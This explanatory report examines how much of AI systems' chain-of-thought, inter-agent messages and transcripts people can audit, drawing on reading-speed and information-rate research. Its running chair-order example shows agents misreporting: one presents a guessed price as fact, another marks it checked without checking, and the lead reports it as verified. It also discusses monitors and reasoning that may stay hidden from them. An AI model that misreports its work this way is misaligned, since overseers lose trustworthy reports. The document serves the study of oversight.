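# How much of AI systems' written reasoning and messages people can audit

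## What people audit when AI systems reason and communicate in words

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. These models solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning first, and developers now train many of them to do so before answering. Developers have also connected models to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and had several copies of a model work on one task. An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. Module is a broader term for any component of an AI system, such as one running copy of a model, that exchanges information with other components.

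AI systems produce a great deal of writing, most of it in ordinary language, which people can read if they have the time. Auditing means reading that writing to learn what a system did or is about to do, and why. This is appealing because the inside of a model consists of numbers from which researchers can so far extract little reliable meaning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, calls written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it is incomplete and may not last.

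### Reasoning, messages and reports

In a hypothetical case, the organiser of a charity dinner asks three agents to find the cheapest supplier of 400 folding chairs. One agent leads, one searches and one checks.

The searcher first writes for its own use: "Supplier B charges $11.20 a chair, which makes $4,480. Its delivery page won't load. Supplier A charges $60 for delivery, so I'll assume B does too." This is a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer or action. The searcher then sends the leader a message between modules: "Supplier B is cheapest, at $4,540 with delivery." The leader forwards the figure to the checker, which writes in its own chain of thought: "I can't open B's delivery page either. The searcher has already confirmed the total, so I'll mark it as checked." Finally, the leader reports to the organiser, a person: "I recommend Supplier B at $4,540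 delivered. A second agent checked the price."

The guess is visible in the searcher's chain of thought, but the message leaves out that the price was a guess, and the report presents it as checked. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real product with a similar layout. A lead agent writes subtasks, several subagents search in parallel, and the lead agent compiles their findings for the user. To limit what gets lost between agents, Anthropic advises letting subagents save their work to files and pass the lead agent only a reference.

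The transcript is the full record of one agent's run. It contains the chain of thought, the messages, every tool call and everything the tools returned. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give much the same list of what an overseer would have to follow. They add that the material is dense, appears quickly and is scattered across components that can change or disappear. Users seldom see the whole transcript. The trace is the part or version of it that an interface shows them.

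Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that works much like the chair-buying team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent has a mailbox, stored as a file on the user's computer, and the user can select any agent in a panel and open its transcript. The user can therefore read the messages, but the design doesn't require anyone to do so. When an agent in planning mode asks the lead to approve its plan, the software approves it immediately, without a review by the lead. Permission prompts still apply to edits and commands.

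Not everyone can read the same text. Programmers who call Claude from their own software receive either a summary of the chain of thought or an empty field, which is the default on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, for safety reasons according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do expose the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users.

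Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may remove the hedging and backtracking a reader would need to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A summary of the searcher's reasoning could easily omit the words "I'll assume". Any claim about how much people can audit has to specify whether those people are the developer's staff or its customers.

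Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token is roughly three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Because the transcripts are long, developers often use a monitor, a model that reads other models' transcripts first and flags some of them for people.

### Why the modules use words

Although the modules of AI systems compute with lists of numbers, they communicate in words, mainly because developers train language models on human writing. These models can already express almost any request, and a second model can act on it without anyone first designing a format. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this versatility as the strength of natural language and ambiguity as one of its drawbacks. If one agent asks for a temperature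 in Fahrenheit and the other has a tool that returns Celsius, the exchange works only if the model knows that both are units of temperature. Tools are another reason to use words, since search engines expect typed queries and command lines expect typed commands.

There is also a technical reason for a single model to reason in words. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks some of the reasoning must go through the text, and that people can by default understand it. They caution that other reasoning, including the incriminating part, might still stay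 out of the text, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Engineers also audit these systems to fix them. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the company could not at first tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, picking poor sources or hitting broken tools. Full tracing let its engineers find the cause. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of agents that exchange internal vectors instead of sentences, calls this readability the decisive advantage of natural language for both debugging and safety review.

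In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) question whether agents should communicate in words. They argue that a sentence loses information about the internal state that produced it, because many different states can produce the same sentence. The receiving agent must guess which state the sender was in, and errors accumulate as messages pass between agents. If developers acted on this argument, agents would communicate more accurately, but people would lose much of the record they can read.

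### Reading, finding and faithfulness

Discussions of oversight often conflate how much of the text people read, how much of what matters they find, and how much of the reasoning is in the text. Inspection share is the fraction of the text produced that a person reads. Recall is the fraction of important items that a review finds, and precision is the fraction of flagged items that are important. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

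The chair order shows how widely inspection share and recall can differ. Suppose the three transcripts total 60,000 tokens and contain two problems the organiser should know about: the searcher guessed the delivery charge, and the checker checked nothing. One reviewer reads all 60,000 tokens, finds a $60 delivery charge plausible and approves the order, so the inspection share is 100 per cent and the recall is zero. A second reviewer searches the transcripts for "assume" and "can't open", reads 300 tokens around the hits and catches both problems, for an inspection share of half a per cent and full recall. The second reviewer's success depended on knowing which words to search for and on the agents having written them down.

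In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, although the browser showed that only two had been added.

Li and colleagues ran a harsher test in which models were the readers. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models a piece of program code, another model's written analysis of the code's security flaws, that model's final answer and the reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury labelled only 4 of those incorrect. The jury also used the label "partially correct" more than twice as often as the humans did, so its count would be higher if any expression of doubt counted as catching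 an error. When the researchers required quoted code as evidence for each claim, the jury accepted almost no analysis as correct. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory, although it had everything needed to see that the claim was wrong. The functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character.

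Neither thorough reading nor good detection establishes that written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it explains what drove the answer. In their other case study, Li and colleagues had models answer factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Whether the written reasoning was faithful remained unknown. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) likewise notes that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even where it does not faithfully explain the answer. The same limit applies to messages between agents. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*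 (2026), which concerns agents in manufacturing, notes that a supervisor can read such messages without decoding them but cannot infer from this that they explain the action.

### Calculating the inspection share

Of the three quantities the inspection share is the easiest to calculate:

inspection share = (readers × hours × tokens read per hour) / tokens produced

The share of a system's tokens that people can read is s = (n × h × r) / T, where n is the number of readers, h the hours each spends reading, r the tokens each reads per hour and T the tokens the system produces over the same period. Human biology limits r but not T. If a company doubles the number of agents and each writes as much as before, s falls by half unless the company also doubles the total reading hours, n × h.

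The formula assumes that no two readers cover the same passage. If a careful review requires two people to read everything independently, s halves. T depends on what is counted. Adding up agents' transcripts counts a message between two agents twice, because it appears in both the sender's and the recipient's transcripts, and including tool outputs can make T much larger. T should also include the reasoning hidden from customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, so a customer who reads every word on the screen may still have read only a small part of what the model wrote.

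Recall equals c × a × d, where c is the fraction of problems that leave some sign in the text, a is the fraction of those signs that are in the passages a reviewer opens, and d is the fraction of the signs in those passages that the reviewer recognises. If the reviewer opens passages at random, a is about s. Searching, or using a good monitor, can raise a far above s. Reading everything sets a to 1 but doesn't change c or d, which is why the first reviewer of the chair order read all the text and still found nothing.

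In practice, nobody can observe recall directly because nobody knows how many problems a set of transcripts contains. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the reviewers catch. The share they catch is an estimate of d, or of a × d if the reviewers also choose what to open. This method can't estimate c, because planted errors are always in the text.

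### What an audit is for

How large s has to be depends on why someone is reading.

The organiser who is about to pay for 400 chairs wants to catch any error before the agent acts. The relevant text is short, perhaps a few hundred tokens about price and delivery, and the rest of the 60,000 hardly matters. The organiser has little time to read, because the agent can do nothing until they answer. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system in the pizza study, requires approval before steps it cannot undo. Each approval takes little reading, but there can be many, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" in which users stop checking what they approve. They suggest asking less often and letting users judge related actions as a batch.

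Detecting misconduct requires reading much more text, because an agent's cheating or deception is rare and could appear anywhere. A random sample covering a share s of the text has only about probability s of including any given passage, so a small sample will usually miss a single serious case. Monitors are appealing because they can read everything and leave people only the flagged transcripts. The human workload then depends on the monitor's precision. If one flag in twenty is genuine, people read twenty flagged transcripts for each real case. Korbak and colleagues observe that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again, since the system can then replace a suspicious action without human review.

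Reconstructing an incident starts from a known harm. If the chairs had arrived with a $400 delivery bill, the organiser could have started at the report and worked back through the message to the searcher's guess. Investigators usually have days or weeks. They can ignore most of what the system wrote, but they need nearly every token of the part that led to the harm, including the raw logs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with those logs to find where the summaries differ from what the agent did. This is possible only if the logs still exist. Claude Code deletes the directory that holds a team's mailboxes when the session ends, and keeps the transcripts only for a period that the user sets.

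## How fast people take in information: the ten-bits-per-second estimate

An organisation can hire more readers or have them work longer, but it can do little about r, the number of tokens each of them reads in an hour. Measurements of reading speed put r at about 19,000. A better-known estimate from neuroscience is that people take in and act on only about ten bits of information per second, whatever they are doing. That estimate counts the choices a person makes, not the text they read, so it is less useful for auditing than it looks.

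### Reading speed in tokens

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. The average for fiction is 260 because its words are shorter. Both figures are lower than scientific and popular writers often cite. People read aloud at about 183 words per minute. Children, older adults and people with English as a second language read more slowly.

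A person reading 238 words per minute reads 14,280 words an hour. At three quarters of a word per token, the reading rate r is 14,280 / 0.75, or about 19,000 tokens an hour, so reading a million tokens takes about 53 hours. The three transcripts of the chair order total 60,000 tokens and would take a little over three hours to read, which is a long time for a $4,540 purchase. The reviewer who searched for "assume" and "can't open" would need about a minute to read the 300 tokens around the hits.

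| How the person takes in the text | Words per minute | Tokens per hour | Hours per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 14,000 | 71 |
| Reading aloud, average | 183 | 14,600 | 68 |
| Silent reading of non-fiction, average | 238 | 19,000 | 53 |
| Listening to fast speech, still with good comprehension | 275 | 22,000 | 45 |
| Silent reading, fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 24,000 | 42 |
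| Speed reading, with reduced comprehension | 700 | 56,000 | 18 |
| Laboratory ceiling, words flashed at one spot | 800 | 64,000 | 16 |

*Does reading speed matter?*, from the Center for Educational Progress, gives the usual adult range and the laboratory ceiling for reading speed. The listening figure comes from *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which cites several studies in which people still understood speech well at up to 275 words per minute. A reviewer would therefore gain little by playing a transcript as fast audio instead of reading it. The similarity between listening and reading speeds also suggests that understanding language limits reading speed more than moving the eyes does.

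All these speeds are for connected prose. An agent's transcript also contains code, file paths and error messages, for which the ratio of three quarters of a word per token doesn't hold. A reader may pass over a file path of many tokens in a moment, then spend a minute on one short line of code. For such material, 19,000 tokens an hour is only a convenient round number.

### Turning behaviour into bits

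In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate how fast people process information of any kind. They collected laboratory studies spanning most of the past century, added records from games and memory contests, and converted each result into bits per second, but ran no new experiments. Zheng told Caltech Magazine, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that she at first refused to believe the answer and searched the literature to test it.

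The game of Twenty Questions illustrates the method. Each yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, so twenty well-chosen questions can single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player, who has a few seconds to think of an item, must have chosen from about a million. Twenty bits over a few seconds is ten bits per second or less.

For behaviour in general, Zheng and Meister start from Shannon's entropy, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about what a person will do in the next second:

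H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)

Here p(aᵢ) is the probability of the i-th possible action. The trouble is that H grows with the precision of the measurement. An observer who records finger positions in microns will find far more distinct actions than one who records them in centimetres. A definite task removes this ambiguity, because some differences matter to the task and others do not. Hitting a different key changes the typed text, while hitting the same key a millisecond later changes nothing. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract the variation that is irrelevant to the task:

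I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows C. When a person does the task without errors, H(A|C) is zero.

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one. This gives

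2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on that predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister explained the result as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters the typist could type in the next second. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

Fingers might be the bottleneck in typing, so another of their examples separates looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. One record solve took 12.78 seconds, of which the competitor spent about 5.5 looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵ (the preprint misprints the exponent as 16). The competitor therefore took in

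65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as much time looking as turning. Zheng and Meister argue that turning would take much longer than looking if hand speed were the main limit.

Memory contests give similar rates even though the contestants must retain the material for minutes. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them correctly, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52!, or about 2²²⁶, possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

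The estimates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. Memorising binary digits and pressing a key to match a light both come in at about 5. Rapid arm movements between targets reach 10 to 12, listening to English about 13, reading 28 to 45, speech 39, and recognising line drawings 30 to 50. Ten is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Zheng and Meister consider many of the individual figures reliable only to within a factor of two. Some are less reliable than that. For example, they list the video game Tetris at about 7 bits per second, but their inputs of 36 equally likely placements and three to four pieces a second give between 15 and 21.

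Such errors hardly matter for the comparison that most interests Zheng and Meister, between what the senses take in and ten bits per second. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about 6 million cones, so the eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is roughly 100 million times the ten-bit estimate, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained the gap. (Caltech's press release, *Thinking Slowly*, gives a trillion bits per second for the senses, a thousand times the paper's figure.) But a factor of two does matter to someone estimating whether a job will take four hours or eight.

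### The entropy of English

The typing result assumes that a character of English carries about one bit. That value comes from an experiment that the engineer Claude Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, trying again after each wrong guess until they got it right. The space counted as a 27th letter. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second guess 8 times. Characters that an English speaker can guess this easily carry little information.

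To convert guesses into bits, Shannon recorded qᵢ, the fraction of characters that the person got on the i-th guess. He proved that for an ideal guesser the entropy per character, F, lies between two bounds:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

If the first guess were always right, q₁ would be 1 and both bounds would be zero. If each of the 27 guesses were equally likely to be right, both bounds would be log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits.

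Shannon took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had a person guess the next letter, varying how much preceding text the person could see. With 100 characters visible, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy on the order of one bit per letter.

Shannon's experiment was small, and he acknowledged considerable sampling error. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next character instead of guess it, because bounds calculated from guesses do not generally converge on the true value. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* mentions a 1996 language model that needed 1.22 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range.

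Shannon also noticed that people guessed somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry. Information density should vary even more in a transcript that contains code and identifiers. A random identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters carries 160 bits, about as much as 27 words of ordinary prose, while a status line that an agent prints after every step carries almost none.

### Why reading comes out at 24 bits per second

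At six characters per word, counting the space, Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute is about 24 characters per second. At one bit per character, that is about 24 bits per second, or 14 to 31 using Shannon's two bounds. Zheng and Meister's estimate for reading is higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, because they derive it from eye movements. The eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, which implies roughly 280 to 450 words per minute. But they also say a speed reader can triple the usual rate to 700 words per minute, which implies a usual rate of about 233, close to Brysbaert's average.

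Part of the gap between 24 and ten bits per second is imprecision, but most of it exists because the two numbers measure different things. Typists and cube solvers show that they took in the information by completing the task, while readers don't have to reproduce the page. The 24 bits per second measure the information in the text a reader passes over, and the reader absorbs less by some unknown factor. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, makes explicit that the ten-bit rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Champions in contests that require them to retain everything manage between 5 and 18 bits per second.

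Measurements of speech give a higher figure than ten bits per second, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that they all convey about 39 bits per second. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research agency CNRS. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly, so the rate per second is nearly the same across languages.

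Zheng and Meister object that 39 bits per second is too high because the calculation leaves out much of the redundancy of language. A listener who has heard "ladies and" needs no further information to supply "gentlemen". *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) describes the 39 bits as a rate at the level of speech sounds. It cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words, from Bergey and DeDeo's study of conversation, *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024). Even if people talk at the same pace in both cases, the estimates differ because they depend on how much the researcher assumes the listener can already predict.

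### The dispute over the figure

Critics have mostly objected to what the survey leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, commented on the survey for The New York Times (2024). He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

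Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). This estimate is too high because it treats each sample as independent of the last, and a knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still bent. But the objection to the ten-bits-per-second estimate still holds, because Zheng and Meister's survey includes no task like crossing rough ground, where people make constant small corrections to stay upright.

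Their paper responds to several objections, including the claim that some people have photographic memory. They argue that people who could absorb a page at a glance would win every memory contest, and no such people have appeared. A 1970 report described a subject who seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots at about 100 bits per second, but no supporting study followed.

On unconscious processing, they cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to edges that spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. Learning this takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over the kitten's whole development. But this example concerns what a brain learns from images, while Sauerbrei's point was about controlling the body. The closest evidence they offer on bodily control is from a fly. They estimated, from published recordings,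 that a tethered fly's turning in response to a moving scene carries 0.62 bits per second. This estimate covers only one dimension of an insect's flight, so it can't establish the rate for a person walking.

The dispute about walking matters little for auditing, because reading a transcript is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. So does the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who appears in the paper's acknowledgements. He told Scientific American that the limit is roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation.

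### What the rates imply for auditing

Dividing the number of bits in a transcript by ten bits per second doesn't give a reliable estimate of how long an audit takes. The chair-buying transcripts contain about 270,000 characters. At one bit per character and ten bits per second, they would take seven and a half hours, more than twice the time a person needs to read them. Under the definition behind the ten-bit figure, the organiser also produces at most one bit of output after three hours of reading, because they either approve the order or refuse it. Nearly all of the work is discarding text that doesn't affect the decision, and the ten-bit figure doesn't measure how long that takes.

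How much a reader learns from a sentence depends on what they expected. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Suppose the organiser is 99 per cent sure that the checker checked the price. Reading that it did gives them about 0.01 bits, and reading that it couldn't open the delivery page gives them about 6.6. Most of a routine transcript confirms what the reader expected, so a person can spend hours on it and learn almost nothing. Reading about the failure to open the page gives fewer bits to a second reader who already suspects the checker, though the failure is equally important to both readers.

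Expectation also affects what people notice. Shannon observed that familiarity with a language lets a proofreader fill in missing or incorrect letters. The same skill could make an auditor miss errors, because they may read the sentence they expect instead of the one on the page. Mistakes are harder to notice when an agent's writing is more fluent and conventional.

Checking a statement takes longer than understanding it. The sentence "Supplier B is cheapest, at $4,540 with delivery" takes a couple of seconds to read. To verify it, the organiser has to find the delivery charge, compare it with the other suppliers' and redo the addition, which could easily take ten minutes. The figure of 19,000 tokens an hour is therefore close to an upper limit for a careful reviewer of ordinary prose, before allowing for lapses of attention.

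Reviewers could try to raise r by skimming, but in research cited by Zheng and Meister, speed readers who reached about 700 words per minute, three times the normal rate, understood less. The laboratory ceiling of 800 words per minute applies to words flashed one after another at a single spot, so the eyes need not move. That would be a poor way to audit an agent, because a reviewer often has to look back from a message to the tool output it describes. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have several "gears" and distinguishes only between reading and scanning.

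Whether skimming helps depends on how much the reader misses. For problems that leave a sign in the text, recall is a × d, where a is the fraction of signs that a reviewer comes across and d is the fraction of those that they recognise. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours and no idea where to look can triple a by reading at 700 words per minute, but they find more problems only if d stays above a third of its normal value. It might well stay that high for a blatant sign, such as an agent writing that it will delete the logs, but probably not for the searcher's "I'll assume B does too". Comprehension scores from speed-reading studies don't measure d, because understanding the gist of a passage is different from noticing one wrong step in it.

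A reader also can't make up the difference by following several agents at once. Zheng and Meister describe conscious thought as strictly serial. In their examples, a guest at a party follows one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If the three agents in the chair order work at the same time, one person can read only one agent's text as it is written and has to catch up on the others later.

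## How many messages a team of agents sends

The three agents in the chair order form three pairs, so one person can catch up on their messages fairly easily. Larger teams are harder to follow because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each agent can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. If every pair talks, 5 agents have 10 conversations and 50 agents have 1,225.

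### Counting messages in 1,902 runs

Agents don't have to message every teammate, so you can't predict how much they write from the number of pairs alone. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, had teams of Claude agents solve small programming tasks and recorded 1,902 runs as networks. In each network, the nodes are the agents and the files they used, and every message, file write and file read is a link with a time and a size. The message counts are exact because the agents sent all messages through a tool that logged them. The file counts are slightly low because the log missed files that agents opened from the command line.

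Most teams had one, two, four or eight agents, and a few had sixteen. In the distributed task, the researchers split the specification of one function into four parts, such as the discount rules and the sort order, and divided them among the agents without saying who had which part. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a process and knew only about the step just before its own. Any agent could message any other. The researchers varied whether the agents could share files and whether one agent was named coordinator, and they ran most configurations ten times. Messages did not concentrate on the coordinator, and teams with a coordinator were not reliably more successful.

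In one set of runs of the distributed task, messages rose steeply with team size:

| Agents | Pairs | Messages per run | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 28.5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 71.3 | 2.5 |

Destefanis and Aste fit a curve in which the number of messages is proportional to nᵏ, where n is the number of agents. Messages grow in proportion to the team's size if k is 1, and with the square of its size if k is 2. For the chained task k was 1.92, so doubling the team multiplied the messages by about 3.8. If messages kept growing with the square of the team's size, from 71 at eight agents, a team of 250 would send about 70,000. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to investigate that many after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

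The distributed task was much less predictable. The researchers ran it in two batches with the same prompts and model, and k was 1.76 in one batch and 2.44 in the other. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in the first batch and 2.0 in the second. Someone planning an audit therefore can't estimate the number of messages from a single trial run.

Destefanis and Aste attribute most of the growth to a round of introductions. "Introduction" here means only the first message from one agent to another, because the network records who wrote to whom and when, but not what they wrote. In one batch of the distributed task, 90 per cent of all the sender-recipient pairs that formed had appeared within the first fifth of the run's messaging period. In the other batch, teams of eight took about three fifths of that period to reach the same share. The explanation fits the distributed task less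 well than the chained one. With eight agents on the distributed task, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of the other seven, so a good deal of the traffic came after the introductions.

Some of the growth also came from agents that had no part of the task. The distributed task has only four parts, so half of an eight-agent team gets none. These four agents sent 62 per cent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

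### Broadcasts and shared files

To separate the effect of team size from the effect of idle agents, Destefanis and Aste built a chain of sixteen steps, enough for each of sixteen agents to have its own. Teams of four sent 21.4 messages per run, teams of eight sent 47.0, and teams of sixteen sent 46.8. The growth stopped because the agents changed how they addressed each other. From teams of eight to teams of sixteen, messages to a single named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Teams of sixteen used only broadcasts in twelve of their twenty runs.

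This levelling off helps an auditor only if they read a central log that holds each message once. A broadcast in a team of sixteen goes to fifteen recipients. If every agent collected its messages, the eight-agent teams received about 120 copies per run (34.6 + 12.3 × 7) and the sixteen-agent teams about 520 (12.2 + 34.0 × 15). An auditor who reads the agents' transcripts one after another would therefore read more than four times as many copies for the larger team, even though it sent no more messages than the smaller one.

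Messages are also a small part of what the agents write. With eight agents on the distributed task, messages came to about 10,500 tokens per run. At 19,000 tokens an hour, a person can read that in a little over half an hour. The runs with sixteen agents each used about 333,000 tokens of input and output, which would take more than 17 hours to read. That total excludes the earlier text that the models process again at every turn.

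When the researchers required agents to coordinate through shared files, messages among eight agents on the distributed task fell from about 10,500 tokens to 1,700. Total output fell by about 42 per cent, because an agent could write something once instead of repeating it to each of the others. On the chained task, where agents already passed their work along in files, the requirement raised the output of eight agents by about 10 per cent. On either task, an auditor who reads only the messages would miss much of the coordination, and a drop in messages may just mean that the agents have moved their discussion into files.

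### How much communication a task requires

The two tasks also produced different patterns of communication. Agents that had to reconstruct one specification talked repeatedly to nearly everyone on their team. Agents on the chained task mostly needed to agree with their neighbours. The average agent on that task had repeated contact with three others in teams of eight, and with 0.3 others in teams of sixteen, not counting broadcasts in the larger teams.

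Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use proofs to study the same question in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They ask how much the members of a team must communicate to get the right answer when they divide a long input among themselves. Their agents are idealised Transformers that send one token at a time, and a broadcast counts as one message however many agents receive it. They find that the amount of communication needed depends on the kind of problem.

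Looking something up takes almost no communication. If each agent holds part of a price list and someone asks for Supplier B's delivery charge, the one agent that finds it sends one message to the manager, whether the team has ten agents or a hundred.

When a team of agents tracks a running state, the total communication grows in proportion to the number of agents. A simple example is deciding whether a string of digits such as 11100100 contains an odd number of ones. Four agents take two digits each, and their counts of ones are even, odd, odd and even. The first agent sends its result to the second, the third sends its result to the fourth, and each recipient combines the two results. The second then sends its combined result to the fourth, which finds that the total is even after three messages in all. With N digits and w agents, the time grows roughly as N/w + log w, so a larger team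 finishes a long string sooner.

A team of agents needs a lot of communication to follow a chain of facts, and in the worst case it saves no time. To find the friend of someone's boss when different agents hold the two facts, the team must ask who the boss is, wait for the answer, and then ask who the boss's friend is. Each further link requires another question and answer, and the team can't ask that question until it has the previous answer.

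Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that if a team can solve a problem with a fixed amount of communication, however long the input, a single agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps. Adding agents to such a problem lets the team handle a longer input but doesn't make the work much faster. Developers who split up a task to save time should therefore expect the agents to produce more messages, which gives auditors more to read.

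None of these problems requires the number of messages to grow with the square of the team's size. Real teams may send more than the minimum partly because they have to work out who knows what, whereas the agents in the proofs follow a protocol designed in advance. If so, giving agents a directory of who holds which information might remove many of the introductions that Destefanis and Aste counted, though neither paper tests this.

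### What it takes to read the records

Software can count a team's messages, but working out why the team failed has required people to read them. For MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, six expert annotators analysed 200 records of agent teams at work. The records came from seven open-source frameworks and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. At an assumed ten tokens a line, one record is about 150,000 tokens, or eight hours of reading. One person would need about 1,600 hours, most of a working year, to read all 200.

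To check that different people would apply the categories in the same way, three annotators independently labelled the same 15 records. If they read every line, this took each of them about 120 hours. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If pₑ is 0.5, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94 per cent of the time. This is high, but it shows only that trained readers applied the same labels to what they saw. Three people can agree on a label and all miss the same problem. The check also covered less than a tenth of the records.

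An auditor can find the common kinds of failure by reading far fewer records than it takes to find the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types of failure. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category and, on average, 81 per cent of the specific types. That average rose to 92 per cent with 200 runs, 95 per cent with 500 and 99 per cent with 2,000. The rarest types included agents misreading a tool's output and agents refusing to revise their position.

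Fifty records as long as those used for MAST would still take about 400 hours to read. They would show what kinds of failure exist, but 50 runs out of 3,211 contain under 2 per cent of the individual failures. The samples also consisted entirely of runs already known to have failed, whereas an auditor often has to find those runs first.

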